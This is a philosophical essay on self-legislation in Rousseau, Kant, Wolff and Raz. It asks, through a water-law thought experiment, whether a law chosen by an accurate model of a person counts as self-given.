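# Self-legislation and whether a law chosen by a model of you is self-given

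## What does it mean to live under a law you give yourself?

Self-legislation means giving oneself the law one must obey. In politics, it describes a people who make the laws they live under. Jean-Jacques Rousseau, the best-known defender of this idea, set it out in *The Social Contract* (1762). In ethics, it describes a person whose moral duties come from her own reason and not from an outside command, a view Immanuel Kant worked out in the 1780s. Both philosophers used the idea to explain how someone can have obligations and still be free.

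Software that predicts people's choices raises a new question about this old idea. A model of a person is anything that takes a question and returns the answer that person would give. It might be a statistical program that has learned from her past decisions, or a full simulation of her mind. If such a model picks a law for her, and it is the one she would have picked, has she still given the law to herself?

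### How can a law bind a free person?

A driver must obey the speed limit even when she would rather not, and the state will fine her if she speeds. Freedom, on an ordinary understanding, means acting on one's own will rather than somebody else's. Every law then seems to take away some freedom, so it seems that nobody could be both under law and fully free.

The American philosopher Robert Paul Wolff, in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), described the problem as a conflict between authority and autonomy. He defined authority as the right to command and to be obeyed. A thief with a gun has power over his victim but no right to the wallet. A government that sends a citizen a tax bill claims that she owes the money and would do wrong to withhold it, even if nobody found out. To obey, in Wolff's sense, is to do what someone tells you because he tells you to.

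For Wolff, autonomy means taking responsibility for one's actions, which includes making the final decision about what one ought to do. An autonomous person can take advice, but only as a mathematician learns from a colleague, by following the proof and seeing for herself that it works, rather than as people take an explorer's word about places they have never visited. She can also do as she is told. On a sinking ship she will probably follow the captain's orders because confusion would lead to deaths, and she would follow a passenger's orders for the same reason if everyone else were doing so. But she never treats the order itself as settling what she should do. A state claims that its orders do settle this, so Wolff thought that an autonomous person must, in general, deny that any state has authority over her.

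One answer is that a law can bind a person without enslaving her if she made it herself, because then no other person's will rules her when she obeys. Rousseau was looking for a form of association in which each member "may still obey himself alone, and remain as free as before".

Wolff argues that a self-given law can bind a citizen because she submits to the whole community and not only to herself. Her neighbours can hold her to a law that she voted for and now finds inconvenient, whereas she could drop a rule made for herself alone whenever she liked.

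Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, proposed a "service conception" of authority, on which an authority is legitimate when people who follow its directives do better at acting on the reasons they already have, whether or not they made the directives themselves. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, sets Raz's view against Wolff's, and the dispute is still open. So a law that people did not give themselves might still have a claim to their obedience, and whether a law is self-given is a narrower question than whether people should comply with it.

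### From self-ruling cities to self-ruling persons

The word "autonomy" combines the Greek words for self and law. The Greek adjective meant "independent" or "living under one's own laws", according to Kleingeld's *Moral Autonomy as Political Analogy*, and the Greeks mostly used it to describe cities. Baldissone's *Antiquities Before Christianities* (2018) traces the noun from the historian Thucydides, who applied it to collective bodies.

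The oldest recorded use of the Greek adjective *autonomos* for a person is in Sophocles' *Antigone*, whose heroine buries her brother against the ruler's orders (McNeill 2011, *Antigone's Autonomy*). The chorus applies the word to her, but not as praise. According to the encyclopedia entry *Autonomy*, the audience was meant to understand that Antigone had put her own judgement above the city's laws, which went against Greek norms.

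The word "autonomy" took a long time to become a term of praise for individuals. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* lists one ancient author, the orator Dio of Prusa (about 50 to 120 AD), who seems to have spoken of autonomous individuals in roughly the modern sense. Medieval philosophers made little use of the concept, and early modern writers applied it to states and to churches that claimed independence from the Pope. Kant then made it central to philosophy, as a feature of the will of any rational being. He had learned much from Rousseau, who never used the word but defined moral freedom as obedience to a law that one prescribes to oneself. Kleingeld argues, however, that Kant's account follows his own theory of just lawmaking more closely than it follows Rousseau's.

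Philosophers today mostly discuss something broader than either of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) separates moral autonomy, the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself, from personal autonomy, which a person can have or lack in any part of her life. A smoker who cannot quit may be autonomous in general but not about cigarettes. The entry also separates autonomy from freedom, which is roughly the ability to do what one wants without obstacles. Autonomy concerns whether the wants that move a person are really her own.

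### Being the author of a life

Raz applied the idea of authorship to whole lives. In *The Morality of Freedom*, he writes that an autonomous person is "part author of his own life", and that such a life bears the marks of what it might have been and of how it came to be what it is (quoted in Burra 2016, *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*).

Suppose two women work as vets and both enjoy it. One chose the work after trying other jobs. The other's family guessed, correctly, that she would take to it, and quietly closed off everything else. Their working days are the same, but Raz would see a difference between their lives because he also looks at the history of a life and the alternatives that were open.

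Authorship in this sense is different from approval, since a reader can agree with every line of a novel without having written it. It is also different from quality, since people can write bad laws for themselves. Burra explains that for Raz a life can be autonomous without being valuable, because autonomy has value only when the person uses it in pursuit of something good. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025) includes the objection that this last claim is too strong. But both sides can agree that who made a choice is a separate question from how good the choice was.

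Raz used "autonomy" both for the achievement of having shaped one's own life and for the capacity to do so. He valued the capacity for the sake of the achievement. The capacity requires adequate mental abilities, a decent range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Two of his examples describe people who are not autonomous because they lack adequate options. The Man in the Pit can choose only among trivial things, and the Hounded Woman can think of nothing except how to stay alive.

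The requirement of independence bears most directly on models. Two people can lack the same options for different reasons. One who lost them to a storm may merely have had bad luck. If someone deliberately took them from the other, they invaded her autonomy, as Burra reads Raz. Her autonomy depends on how other people treated her as well as on which options she has left. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* describes the account as deeply relational for this kind of reason.

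Raz was judging lives, so his view may not carry over directly to single laws. A woman could live under one rule she did not make and still be the author of nearly everything else in her life. He also allowed that some options are too trivial for their loss to matter. However, he thought making certain choices can become a symbol of a person's standing, so taking them away expresses contempt even when little depends on the outcome. The right to vote can have this meaning, more in some countries than in others. Deciding even a small matter in someone's place may therefore wrong her.

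### Three things a model can supply

When people talk about what a model of someone "decided", they may have quite different services in mind.

The model may supply evidence of what she would choose, as an old friend does by saying that she would surely be in favour. That evidence may be excellent, but it is not her vote. An assembly could use it to draft a proposal she is likely to accept, and she could consult it herself before deciding.

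A model's output may stand in for a person's choice, but only if someone adopts a rule that counts the output as her vote. The model's accuracy makes such a rule more sensible but does not put it into force. Officials could also adopt a rule that counted a coin toss as her vote.

When a citizen who cannot attend the assembly sends a proxy with instructions on how to vote, Wolff thinks the result obliges her exactly as if she had been in the room. The proxy carries out a choice she has already made. An elected representative who votes as he imagines his constituents would like has no such choice to carry out, and Wolff denies that they are autonomous under the laws he helps to pass, even if they are pleased with the outcome. A model that answers a question its subject has never considered is closer to this representative than to the proxy.

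Finally, the model may make a choice itself. A table of past votes chooses nothing, but a complete simulation of a person might consider the proposal, weigh its drawbacks and settle on an answer much as the person would. If that process amounts to choosing, we still have to ask whose choice it was. Many systems fall between the table and the simulation, and it is unclear at what point choosing begins.

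One machine can do all of this at once, but it is also possible to do some of it without the rest. A table could stand in for someone under a suitable rule without choosing anything, and a simulation could make a choice that no rule counts as anyone's vote.

### The water law

Seven households share a water source and are considering a law that would limit how much each may take. Each household has one vote, and the law passes only if all seven vote yes. Six vote yes in person. The seventh vote belongs to Ana, and a model of her casts it. The model's output is yes, so the law takes effect and limits Ana's water along with everyone else's.

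The example uses unanimity because of an argument in Wolff. He found one genuine solution to the conflict between authority and autonomy, which he called unanimous direct democracy, in which every member votes on every issue and a single no defeats a proposal. Nobody in such a community faces a law she did not will. He thought its conditions were too restrictive for it to apply often, but that it could work in a community with one all-absorbing ideal, such as some Israeli kibbutzim, or among self-interested people who each see that they gain more by cooperating than by leaving. Seven households with one source of water could well be the second kind.

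Even under a unanimous rule, one of the six neighbours may badly want more than her share in a dry August. She still has to admit that the limit is her own, because she voted for it, just as Wolff's citizen who votes for a system of arbitration has to accept a ruling that goes against him. The same would be true of Ana if she had voted yes in person.

A majority rule would complicate the example. Six votes would be enough without Ana's, and we would have to ask whether an outvoted citizen is the author of a law she opposed, which is a hard problem even when no model is involved. Under unanimity, the law can't pass without the seventh yes, and the only unusual thing about the law is the source of that vote.

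The model can come into the story in four ways:

- FORECAST: Officials run a predictive model of Ana without asking her and enter its answer as her vote. She hears about the law afterwards.
- MANDATE: Ana appointed the model in advance to cast her vote. She did not tell it how to vote on this law.
- COPY: The model is an exact duplicate of Ana's mind, which thinks the proposal over as she would.
- IMPROVED: The model is Ana with more knowledge and more time. It has, for instance, understood the reports on the water supply that she never got round to reading.

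Ana has not appointed the model in COPY or IMPROVED, so if its vote is hers in those cases, this must be because of what the model is. In MANDATE, it would have to be because of something she did. FORECAST has neither basis, only the fact that Ana would have voted yes.

### Why assume that the model is accurate?

Real models of people make mistakes, and a law that rests on a mistaken vote is easy to criticise because Ana would have said no. The harder question is whether an accurate model would be enough, so the model is accurate in all four versions. In the first three, it gives the answer Ana would have given if someone had put the proposal to her at the time of the vote. In IMPROVED, it gives the answer she would have given with the extra knowledge and time. This assumes that there is a definite answer to what she would have done, which one could dispute.

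The assumption also answers some of Wolff's objections to representatives. He argued that a representative has no duty to vote as his constituent would, and no effective way to find out what she prefers. An accurate model of Ana answers the second objection and most of the first, since its vote matches hers. Greater accuracy does not answer his remaining objection, that the constituent has not joined in making the law, either in person or through an agent who follows her instructions.

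The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished four meanings of "autonomy", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of governing oneself, a personal ideal, and a set of rights that express one's sovereignty over oneself. The model's vote did not diminish Ana's capacity to govern herself. It is less clear that she governed herself on this occasion, and in FORECAST the officials may have infringed her rights.

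Each version has a variant in which Ana learns what happened and says no. She can do this even if the model is accurate, because the model answered whether to adopt the limit, and she is deciding whether to accept a law that others passed with a vote she never cast. She may think the limit sensible, and admit that she would have voted for it, and still refuse. She may also have changed her mind since the vote. In IMPROVED, the model represents a better-informed Ana, so the actual Ana, who has not read the reports, may simply think that the limit is too low.

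## Why did Rousseau hold that a will cannot be represented?

Rousseau thought that people could obey a law and still obey only themselves if they had made it together. He concluded that nobody else could make it for them. If he was right, a model cannot consent to the water law for Ana. But he was arguing against kings and members of parliament, who have interests of their own. An accurate model of Ana has none, so some of his reasons may not apply to it.

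### One person, two roles

In Book I of *The Social Contract*, Rousseau imagines people who can no longer survive separately and have to combine their strength. In his solution, each person gives himself and all his rights to the whole community. Rousseau thought this would leave them free. Everyone gives up the same things, so nobody gains by making the terms harsh. Each member also gains the same rights over the others as they gain over him, so nobody has a master.

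Everyone then has two roles. As a citizen, a person is part of the Sovereign, Rousseau's name for the whole people acting as lawmaker. As a subject, she must obey the laws the Sovereign makes. This is why her fellow citizens can hold her to a law she helped to make, as Wolff also argued. The Sovereign has only one role, so it is like a person who makes a contract with himself and can drop it whenever he likes. Rousseau infers that no law, not even the social contract, can bind the people as a whole against its will.

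By joining, people lose their natural liberty to take whatever they can get, and they gain a civil liberty that the community's will limits and protects. Rousseau says they also gain moral liberty, the freedom of obeying a law they prescribe to themselves, whereas acting on mere appetite is slavery.

### What counts as a law?

For Rousseau, a law is a decision that the whole people makes about the whole people. Everyone must have a part in making it, and it must deal with kinds of people and actions rather than with named individuals. A people can set up a monarchy by law, but it can't choose the king by law, because that decision concerns one man. He thought this definition explains how people can be both free and subject to the laws, since the laws only record what they will.

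The water limit is general in what it covers, because it applies to all seven households. A rule that halved only Ana's share would not be general. Whether the limit is general in its source is less clear. Rousseau says that a general will need not be unanimous, but that every vote must be counted, and that "any exclusion is a breach of generality". In FORECAST, the officials count seven votes, including the model's vote in Ana's name, but they never asked Ana. Whether they have excluded her depends on whether the model's vote is hers.

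A law records the general will, which is the will of a people directed at its common good. Rousseau contrasts it with the particular will each person has as a private individual, and with the "will of all", which is only the sum of those private wills. *Three General Wills in Rousseau* (2022) illustrates the difference with a road that a community has to pay for. Each citizen would like to use the road for free but also favours sharing the cost fairly. If the assembly votes on exempting Jones, then Perez, and so on, and nobody trades votes, every proposal fails because it benefits one person at everyone else's expense, and only the fair division of the cost is left.

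### Why can't the people hand over its will?

Rousseau argues in Book II that a people can never alienate its sovereignty, that is, give away or sell its power to make laws. It can give officials the power to carry out the laws, but it cannot transfer its will.

Rousseau's argument begins with one man who claims to will on the people's behalf. This man may happen to want what the people wants on some question, but Rousseau thinks the agreement cannot last, because an individual's will tends to favour some people over others, while the general will tends towards equality. Even if it did last, that would be luck, and the people would have no guarantee of it.

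Rousseau also finds it absurd for a will to bind itself for the future. The Sovereign can say that it now wills what this man wills, but it cannot say, "What he wills tomorrow, I too shall will". He adds that no will has to consent to something that is bad for the one whose will it is. A people that simply promises to obey therefore stops being a people, because it now has a master.

An accurate model deals with the worry about lasting agreement. Ana's model has no household of its own to favour, and its answers match hers because somebody built it to match her. The agreement therefore comes from skill, which Rousseau thought could not produce it. If accurate models of all seven residents voted, they would reach the same result as the residents would have. The match would last only if the models were updated as the residents changed, and anyone who doubted the models would find it hard to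 check them without holding a vote among the residents.

Rousseau's claim about the future does not depend on the model's accuracy, but it does not show on its own that a model cannot vote for Ana. Suppose she says, "Whatever the model answers tomorrow, I will too." If she means that the answer will bind her even if she objects to it, she is attempting what Rousseau calls absurd. But she may only mean that she expects the model's answer to match whatever she then wants. In that case, she has not bound her future will, because the model follows it. So Rousseau's claim rules out giving the model the last word, but not letting it vote as long as Ana can overrule it.

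To rule that out as well, Rousseau needs his claim in Book III that a will "is either the same, or other; there is no intermediate possibility". A deputy's will is therefore a different will from the people's even when the two agree.

Having the same will can mean two things. Ana and her neighbour may both will a limit on water, and so will the same thing, but they still have two wills because each does her own willing. If willing the same thing is enough, an accurate model passes Rousseau's test. He seems to have had the stricter sense in mind, since even when he imagines a people agreeing with one man, he has the people declare that it now wills what the man wills. But he never argues that guaranteed agreement would fall short, and he didn't need to, because he thought nobody could guarantee it.

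### When silence counts as consent

At the end of his argument about sovereignty, Rousseau concedes that the commands of rulers can pass for the general will as long as the people is free to oppose them and does not. Similarly, he says that yesterday's law does not bind the people today, but a people that could repeal a law and doesn't is continually confirming it. In an early draft known as the Geneva Manuscript, quoted in *Three General Wills in Rousseau*, he wrote that citizens commit themselves to what everyone wills now, not to what everyone willed in the past.

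This might allow a model to make laws after all, since any law it issued would stand for as long as the people chose not to repeal it. But Rousseau distrusted silence because, he says, governments forbid people to speak and then count their silence as support. The decemvirs, ten officials whom the Romans appointed to write their laws, tried to stay in power by forbidding the people to assemble. So Rousseau wanted regular assemblies that no official could cancel. Each would open with separate votes on whether to keep the present form of government and whether to leave the present officials in charge.

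In FORECAST, Ana's silence is no evidence that she accepts the law until she hears about it. If repeal then takes all seven votes, she can't undo the law alone, although her no would have defeated the proposal. A right to object afterwards would therefore give her much less than the vote she missed. If any one household could cancel the law, her silence would be better evidence that she accepts it. But Rousseau was writing about the silence of a whole people, and he may not have let one citizen's silence replace her vote.

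### Deputies who are only stewards

Later in the book, Rousseau sounds stricter. He says that deputies are merely the people's stewards and cannot settle anything finally, and that a law the people has not ratified in person is "null and void". The English think they are free, but he says they are free only while electing members of parliament. This could fit with what he says about silence if silence can confirm old laws and rulers' everyday commands, while a new law needs a vote.

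Rousseau did not object to representatives who carry out laws, because they supply force, not will. He could have accepted a machine that read Ana's water meter and fined her for using too much.

Rousseau opposes deputies partly because of what they do to citizens. People who prefer money to public service pay soldiers to fight for them and name deputies so that they can stay at home, and in the end the soldiers enslave them and the deputies sell their country. Rousseau thinks that once people start asking what public affairs have to do with them, the state is as good as lost. An accurate model would not ease this worry and might make it worse, since Ana would have less reason to attend. But the worry is about what happens to a community over many years, and it does not show that one vote cast by a model fails to be Ana's.

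Rousseau admitted that he saw no way for a modern people to make its laws in person unless its city was very small. Seven households could do it, but Poland was too large, so in his *Considerations on the Government of Poland*, written in the early 1770s, he accepted deputies on condition that they follow their constituents' instructions exactly and answer to them afterwards. Such a deputy resembles Wolff's proxy, who carries out a decision that someone else has already made. Ana's model in MANDATE is different because she gave it no instructions about water. If she had told it to accept any limit above a certain amount, its case would be much closer to that of the Polish deputies. Thomas Hobbes, by contrast, had argued that people could authorize a ruler in advance to act for them on any matter.

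### The Lawgiver

Rousseau knew that a people might make its laws badly. It always wants what is good for it, he says, but it does not always see what that is. So he introduces the Lawgiver, an exceptional person who designs a new state's laws.

Rousseau's ideal Lawgiver would be an intelligence that understands all human passions and feels none of them. It would know our nature "through and through" without sharing it, and it would care about our happiness although its own did not depend on us. Rousseau remarks that it would take gods to give men laws. His description would also suit an ideal model of a whole population.

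Yet Rousseau gives the Lawgiver no power to legislate. One reason is that a person who controls both the laws and the people could use the laws to serve his own passions. That is why Lycurgus, the legendary lawgiver of Sparta, gave up his throne before writing its laws, and why many Greek cities asked foreigners to write theirs. This objection might not apply to a model without passions, but it might still apply to the people who built it.

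Rousseau's other reasons would apply to any Lawgiver. Only the general will can bind citizens, and nobody can be sure that one person's will agrees with it until the people has voted freely. The people cannot give up its right to make law even if it wants to. Even the decemvirs told the Romans that no proposal could become law without their consent, and urged them to make their own laws.

In Rousseau's account, a new people does not yet understand why good laws are worth the sacrifices they demand, so the Lawgiver cannot win its consent by argument, and he has no right to use force. The Lawgiver instead attributes his laws to the gods, which Rousseau calls "persuading without convincing". People who vote freely for a law because they believe a god wrote it have ratified it in person, but it is doubtful how much of their own judgement went into the vote.

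*Three General Wills in Rousseau* finds a worse version of this problem in the Geneva Manuscript, where the people know the general will only through the Lawgiver's laws and so have no independent way to judge whether those laws are good. The paper argues that Rousseau noticed this and cut or rewrote the passages that caused it before he published the book in 1762. In the published version, citizens can recognise their common good for themselves once their society is well ordered.

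### How can the outvoted citizen be free?

The water law needs all seven votes, so nobody in the example has to obey a law she voted against. Rousseau required unanimity only for the social contract, and anyone who opposes that contract stays outside it. After that, the majority's vote binds everyone, although he thought more serious questions should require a larger majority and urgent ones a smaller majority.

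He therefore had to explain how someone can vote no and still be free when the law passes. In the chapter called *Voting*, he answers that the assembly asks citizens whether the proposal agrees with the general will, not whether they approve of it, and each vote is an opinion on that question. Suppose that the water law needed only a majority, and that Ana voted no while her six neighbours voted yes. She would learn that she had been mistaken about the general will, which is also her own will as a citizen. If her opinion had won, Rousseau says, she would have achieved the opposite of what she willed and would not have been free.

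*Three General Wills in Rousseau* reports a problem that the philosopher Christopher Bertram found with that last remark. If Ana's opinion had won, the count would have shown that it was the general will after all, so she could not have both won and been mistaken. The remark makes sense only if a count can be wrong about the general will.

Rousseau says, however, that the majority's vote is decisive only while the majority still has the qualities of the general will. If Ana's neighbours voted for the limit because it would ruin her farm and let them buy it cheaply, their six votes would be no evidence that she was mistaken.

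It may still seem strange that Ana finds out what she wills from other people's votes. In Book I, Rousseau even says that a citizen who refuses to obey the general will must be "forced to be free". Isaiah Berlin later warned that rulers can use the idea of a person's "real" self to coerce her in her own name.

The outvoted citizen also makes it harder to say what counts as an accurate model. One model might correctly predict that Ana would vote no, while another might correctly determine that the limit agrees with the general will, and vote yes. If Rousseau is right that the general will is Ana's own will as a citizen, the second model has given her real answer, even though she would have voted no.

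### Is the general will there to be found?

Some readers take Rousseau to mean that the general will is a fact about what is good for everyone in a community, and that voting is a way of finding it. Others take him to mean that there is no general will on a question until the citizens have voted on it. On the first reading, a model might find the general will before anyone votes. On the second, it could at most predict what the general will is going to be, just as an expert may correctly predict what a painting will sell for, though it has no sale price until somebody buys it.

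Grofman and Feld (1988), in *Rousseau's General Will*, defend a version of the first reading. They argue that Rousseau believed there is a common good, that citizens sometimes misjudge it, and that the most reliable way to find it is for the assembly to vote while everyone honestly tries to identify it. They also argue that the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet shared these assumptions in his 1785 work on the reliability of group judgements.

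Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a question with one right and one wrong answer. In its simplest form, an odd number *n* of voters judge independently, each with the same probability *p* of being right. The probability that the majority is right is the sum of C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) over every *k* greater than *n*/2, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. If each of the seven households is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 71% of the time. With 101 such voters, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, adding voters makes the majority less reliable.

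On this reading, a vote is a measuring instrument, and a better instrument could replace it. A single model that was right 90% of the time would do better than the seven households voting together. The theorem explains why a majority can be more reliable than its members, but it gives no reason to consult the members if something else is more reliable than the majority.

Estlund, Waldron and colleagues (1989) debated this reading in *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest*. Estlund agrees that Rousseau's voters are giving opinions about an independent fact, but he thinks Grofman and Feld misdescribe the danger of factions. Grofman and Feld worry that people who vote as a bloc reduce the effective number of independent voters. Estlund thinks it matters at least as much that these voters answer the wrong question, asking what is good for their faction instead of what is good for everyone.

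Both points apply to models. If all seven households relied on models with the same flaw, their votes would be wrong in the same cases, and seven votes would be little better than one. And a model of Ana would have to predict her opinion about the common good. Accurately predicting her tastes, such as what she likes to buy or how much water she enjoys using, would not be enough.

There may also be no common good to find. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy several reasonable-seeming conditions at once. Estlund argues that if the common good depends on how individuals' interests rank the options, this result affects the common good as well as voting procedures, since some sets of interests have nothing in common. He suggests a possible reply, that people with such interests may not form a political community. Rousseau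 similarly thought that no society could exist without some interest that all its members share.

*Rousseau's General Will and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* rejects Grofman and Feld's reading altogether. It argues that, for Rousseau, the majority's opinion makes the general will what it is and is not just strong evidence of it. If so, there is no independent right answer for the majority to reach, so the theorem cannot explain why Rousseau trusted majorities.

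Rousseau's words give some support to each side. He says that the people is often deceived about its own good, and that the general will survives unchanged even in a citizen who sells his vote. Both remarks suggest that the general will is a fact voters can miss. But he also calls the laws records of our wills and says that we find the general will by counting votes. His claim that the general will is *toujours droite* does not settle the question, because translators have rendered the phrase both as "always right" and as "always within its rights".

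His views may also have changed. In the *Discourse on Political Economy* (1755), he said that rulers who act justly can be sure of following the general will, and that a well-meaning government rarely needs to call an assembly. On that view, a government with a good enough model of its citizens would hardly need to consult them. *Three General Wills in Rousseau* argues that he had given up this view by 1762. In *The Social Contract*, according to the paper, each citizen has a general will of her own, directed at the common good, and these wills become law only when the citizens judge a proposal and declare their judgement by voting.

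The paper bases this largely on what Rousseau changed between drafts, though other scholars, such as David Lay Williams, still treat the earlier essay as a guide to his settled view. It also relies partly on the claim that nobody knows enough to work out the common good without a vote, which a sufficiently good model could make false. But it also argues for voting because citizens make themselves free by willing the law, and no amount of knowledge in a model could replace that.

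### Could a model draft the law?

If there is no general will on a question until the citizens vote, the Lawgiver's text is only a proposal, however wise he is, and so is a model's. The limit in FORECAST would then lack Ana's part in the general will, no matter how accurate the prediction was. A model could still do the Lawgiver's work by studying the water supply, writing the limit and explaining it to the residents, who could then vote on it.

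If the general will is a fact, it is harder to see why the Lawgiver may not legislate. Rousseau argues that nobody can be sure of the Lawgiver's judgement until the people has voted, but this argument would lose its force against a model that everyone had good grounds to think reliable. He would then have to rely on his claim that the people cannot give up its right to legislate. That position is still coherent, since a doctor may know for certain which treatment is best for a patient and still need the patient's consent. Knowing what is good for someone does not give one the right to impose it. But the need for consent does not follow from the fact that one treatment is best, and Rousseau would likewise need a separate reason why a correct law has to be the people's own act. His remarks about people obeying only themselves are the most likely place to find one.

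Under both readings, a model may write a proposal for the residents to vote on, but the problem from the Geneva Manuscript could return. Suppose the model drafts the water law, summarises the reports on the supply and answers the residents' questions about both. Ana then votes in person, as Rousseau required, but everything she knows about the limit comes from the model that proposed it. If the limit were bad for her, she could not find out before voting.

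## Does Kant's self-given law require an act of legislation?

Rousseau's citizens give themselves laws by meeting and voting, and nobody else may do it for them. Kant applied the idea of lawmaking to morality, where nobody meets or votes. If a law can be a person's own without her making it at any particular moment, Ana's missing vote may matter less than it would for Rousseau.

### The will as lawgiver

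Kant introduced moral autonomy in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He thought earlier moral philosophers had all failed because, though they saw that duty ties people to laws, they never considered that these might be people's own laws. If a law comes from somewhere else, such as a king or a god, a person needs some further motive to obey it, like hope of reward. Kant called this condition heteronomy. Its commands have the form "I ought to do this because I want that", and they no longer apply once the person loses that desire.

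Moral duties do not lapse in this way. Schaab's *Kant on Autonomy of the Will* explains how Kant got from this ordinary idea to autonomy. Suppose two people help a neighbour in trouble. One is sympathetic and enjoys helping, while the other has no such feelings and helps because it is her duty. Kant sees moral worth only in the second person's action. Both have the same purpose, so the worth must come from the principle she acts on, which Kant calls her maxim. She is not following a desire, so only the question of whether her maxim could be a law for everybody is left to guide her. This gives Kant's supreme principle of morality, the Categorical Imperative: act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will to be a universal law.

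Suppose the water limit is in force and Ana thinks about pumping extra water at night. Her maxim is to exceed the limit whenever nobody will notice. She can't will that everyone do this, because her plan works only if her neighbours keep to the limit and leave some water for her to take.

Kant also puts the principle in terms of lawmaking, saying that each person should regard her will as giving universal laws through its maxims. He writes that the will is subject to the law "in such a way that it must also be viewed as self-legislating", and that it is subject to the law only for that reason. A few pages later, he says that a dutiful person has sublimity because she is the moral law's lawgiver, not merely because she is subject to it.

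Kant imagines a community of rational beings, the realm of ends, whose members are subject to the laws they give. A "head" of this realm would give laws without being subject to them, but the head must have no needs and unlimited power, and Kant thinks only God qualifies. Ana's model is neither a member nor a head, because it votes for a limit that restricts Ana's water and not its own, and it has none of the qualifications of a head.

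### Who is the author of a law?

In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant defines a lawgiver as one who commands through a law. The lawgiver is the author of people's obligation to obey the law, but not always the author of the law itself, that is, of what it requires. If he is the author of both, Kant says, the law is contingent and chosen.

Schaab notes that Kant seems to have thought the moral law has no author, since nobody decided what it commands. Kant allows us to think of God as commanding us to do our duties, but God would then be commanding what was already our duty.

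The water limit does have an author. The households may be able to work out by reason that they should share fairly in a drought, but not that the limit should be 400 litres a day rather than 380, so somebody has to choose the number. Under Kant's distinction, one party can write the limit and another can make it binding. In the example, the model casts the seventh vote, so it helps to create the obligation, whoever wrote the limit.

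### The paradox of self-legislation

As Wolff noted, people can drop rules they make only for themselves. Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), called the idea of legislating for oneself absurd. She compared it to describing every decision a person makes as a vote won one to nil. She argued that a legislator needs superior power over those who must obey, and nobody has superior power over herself.

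Kant raised this problem in the *Metaphysics of Morals*. He observed that whoever imposes an obligation can also release people from it, so a person who obliged herself would not really be under an obligation. He answered that we can consider the same human being both as a natural creature with inclinations and as a being with the pure practical reason that all rational beings share. The second gives the law to the first, which cannot cancel it.

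Another problem is why anyone would adopt one law rather than another. Kleingeld and Willaschek (2019), in *Autonomy Without Paradox*, quote a well-known statement of it by Terry Pinkard, a historian of German philosophy. If we impose a principle on ourselves, we presumably have a reason. If we had that reason beforehand, we did not impose it on ourselves, but Kant seems to hold that only what we impose on ourselves can bind us. If we had no reason beforehand, the choice was arbitrary. O'Shea, in *A Law of One's Own*, sums this up by saying that self-legislation is either redundant or arbitrary.

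The paradox is most serious for someone who thinks that all reasons come from self-legislation. The seven households do not need to think this. Before they vote, they already have good reasons to limit their water use, because the supply is short. The vote still has a purpose, because it settles whether the limit is 380 litres or 400, and those reasons would support either. One household also cannot undo the law by changing its mind. The paradox therefore does little harm to political lawmaking, but it threatens the claim that morality gets its authority from an act of the will.

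### Can a law be one's own if nobody enacts it?

Christine Korsgaard, an American Kantian, tries to show that human beings cannot avoid legislating for themselves. As O'Shea reports her argument, people can step back from any impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason to act, so they can't just follow their instincts. They need a principle, and it must be their own because they would have no reason to accept one that came from outside.

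Korsgaard thinks people find their principles in "practical identities", such as being a sister or a vegetarian. A person could give up any one of these, but if she gave up all of them she would have no reasons to act. By keeping some, she shows that she values herself as a being who needs reasons. Korsgaard argues that everyone who acts is committed to valuing rational agency in this way, so self-legislation is not wholly arbitrary.

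O'Shea objects that this shows why Ana must have some identity but not which one. Korsgaard holds that justification should continue until it makes no sense to ask "why?" again, and she criticises her opponents for stopping too soon. But Ana can sensibly ask whether to put her farm before her friends. Korsgaard might reply that morality rules out certain identities and leaves people free to choose among the rest. O'Shea answers that her theory would then be very strict about morality and give almost no guidance about anything else, although most of our deliberation is about other things. He accepts that wanting to read one novelist rather than another on a train is reason enough to do so, but he is more worried about questions like what sort of person to be.

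Andrews Reath, another Kantian, weakens the idea of "giving" a law. On his view, rational willing has a principle built into it, and a person gives herself the law when she understands that this principle comes from her own will and lets it guide her. She never enacts the law, so she cannot repeal it. The disadvantage is that this hardly resembles legislation.

### Did Kant say that we legislate the Moral Law?

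Kleingeld and Willaschek argue that Kant never unequivocally says that we legislate the Moral Law, the claim both sides have been defending or attacking. The Moral Law is the supreme principle, which we know as the Categorical Imperative. They distinguish it from moral laws, which are particular duties, such as the duty not to lie, that we reach by applying this principle to our maxims. They argue that Kant is writing about moral laws when he writes about autonomy.

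Much of their case depends on context. Kant explains his claim that the will must be viewed as self-legislating by describing a will that gives laws through its maxims. These are particular laws, like the law against lying, whereas the Moral Law is the test that maxims have to pass. He also says that we should act "as if" we were giving laws, or "regard" ourselves as giving them, which suggests a thought experiment rather than an event. When he asks why the Moral Law binds us, in the last part of the *Groundwork*, he does not answer that we made it.

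In a harder passage from the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant writes that pure reason gives the human being a universal law called the moral law. Kleingeld and Willaschek reply that the giver and the receiver differ here, because reason gives the law to a creature that also has inclinations. They argue only that none of the passages has to be read in the usual way and that their own reading is more natural, and they do not claim to have ruled out a loose sense of "legislate" like Reath's.

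Their interpretation removes the paradox. The Moral Law is a basic principle of practical reason that nobody legislated, just as nobody legislated the laws of logic. We become aware of it when we start to form maxims, and no deeper principle supports it. Our particular duties follow from the Moral Law, so we can't abolish them. This view may disappoint readers who hoped autonomy would explain the Moral Law's authority, since it holds that nothing does.

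Bernstein (2023), in *Autonomy and Objective Moral Constructivism*, objects that this position is not new. She argues that John Rawls had already interpreted Kant this way in his lectures, so not everyone in the debate assumed that the Moral Law must be legislated by us or by someone else. She also complains that Kleingeld and Willaschek do not explain terms such as "legislate" and "the will", and that they conflate questions about the Moral Law with questions about moral obligation.

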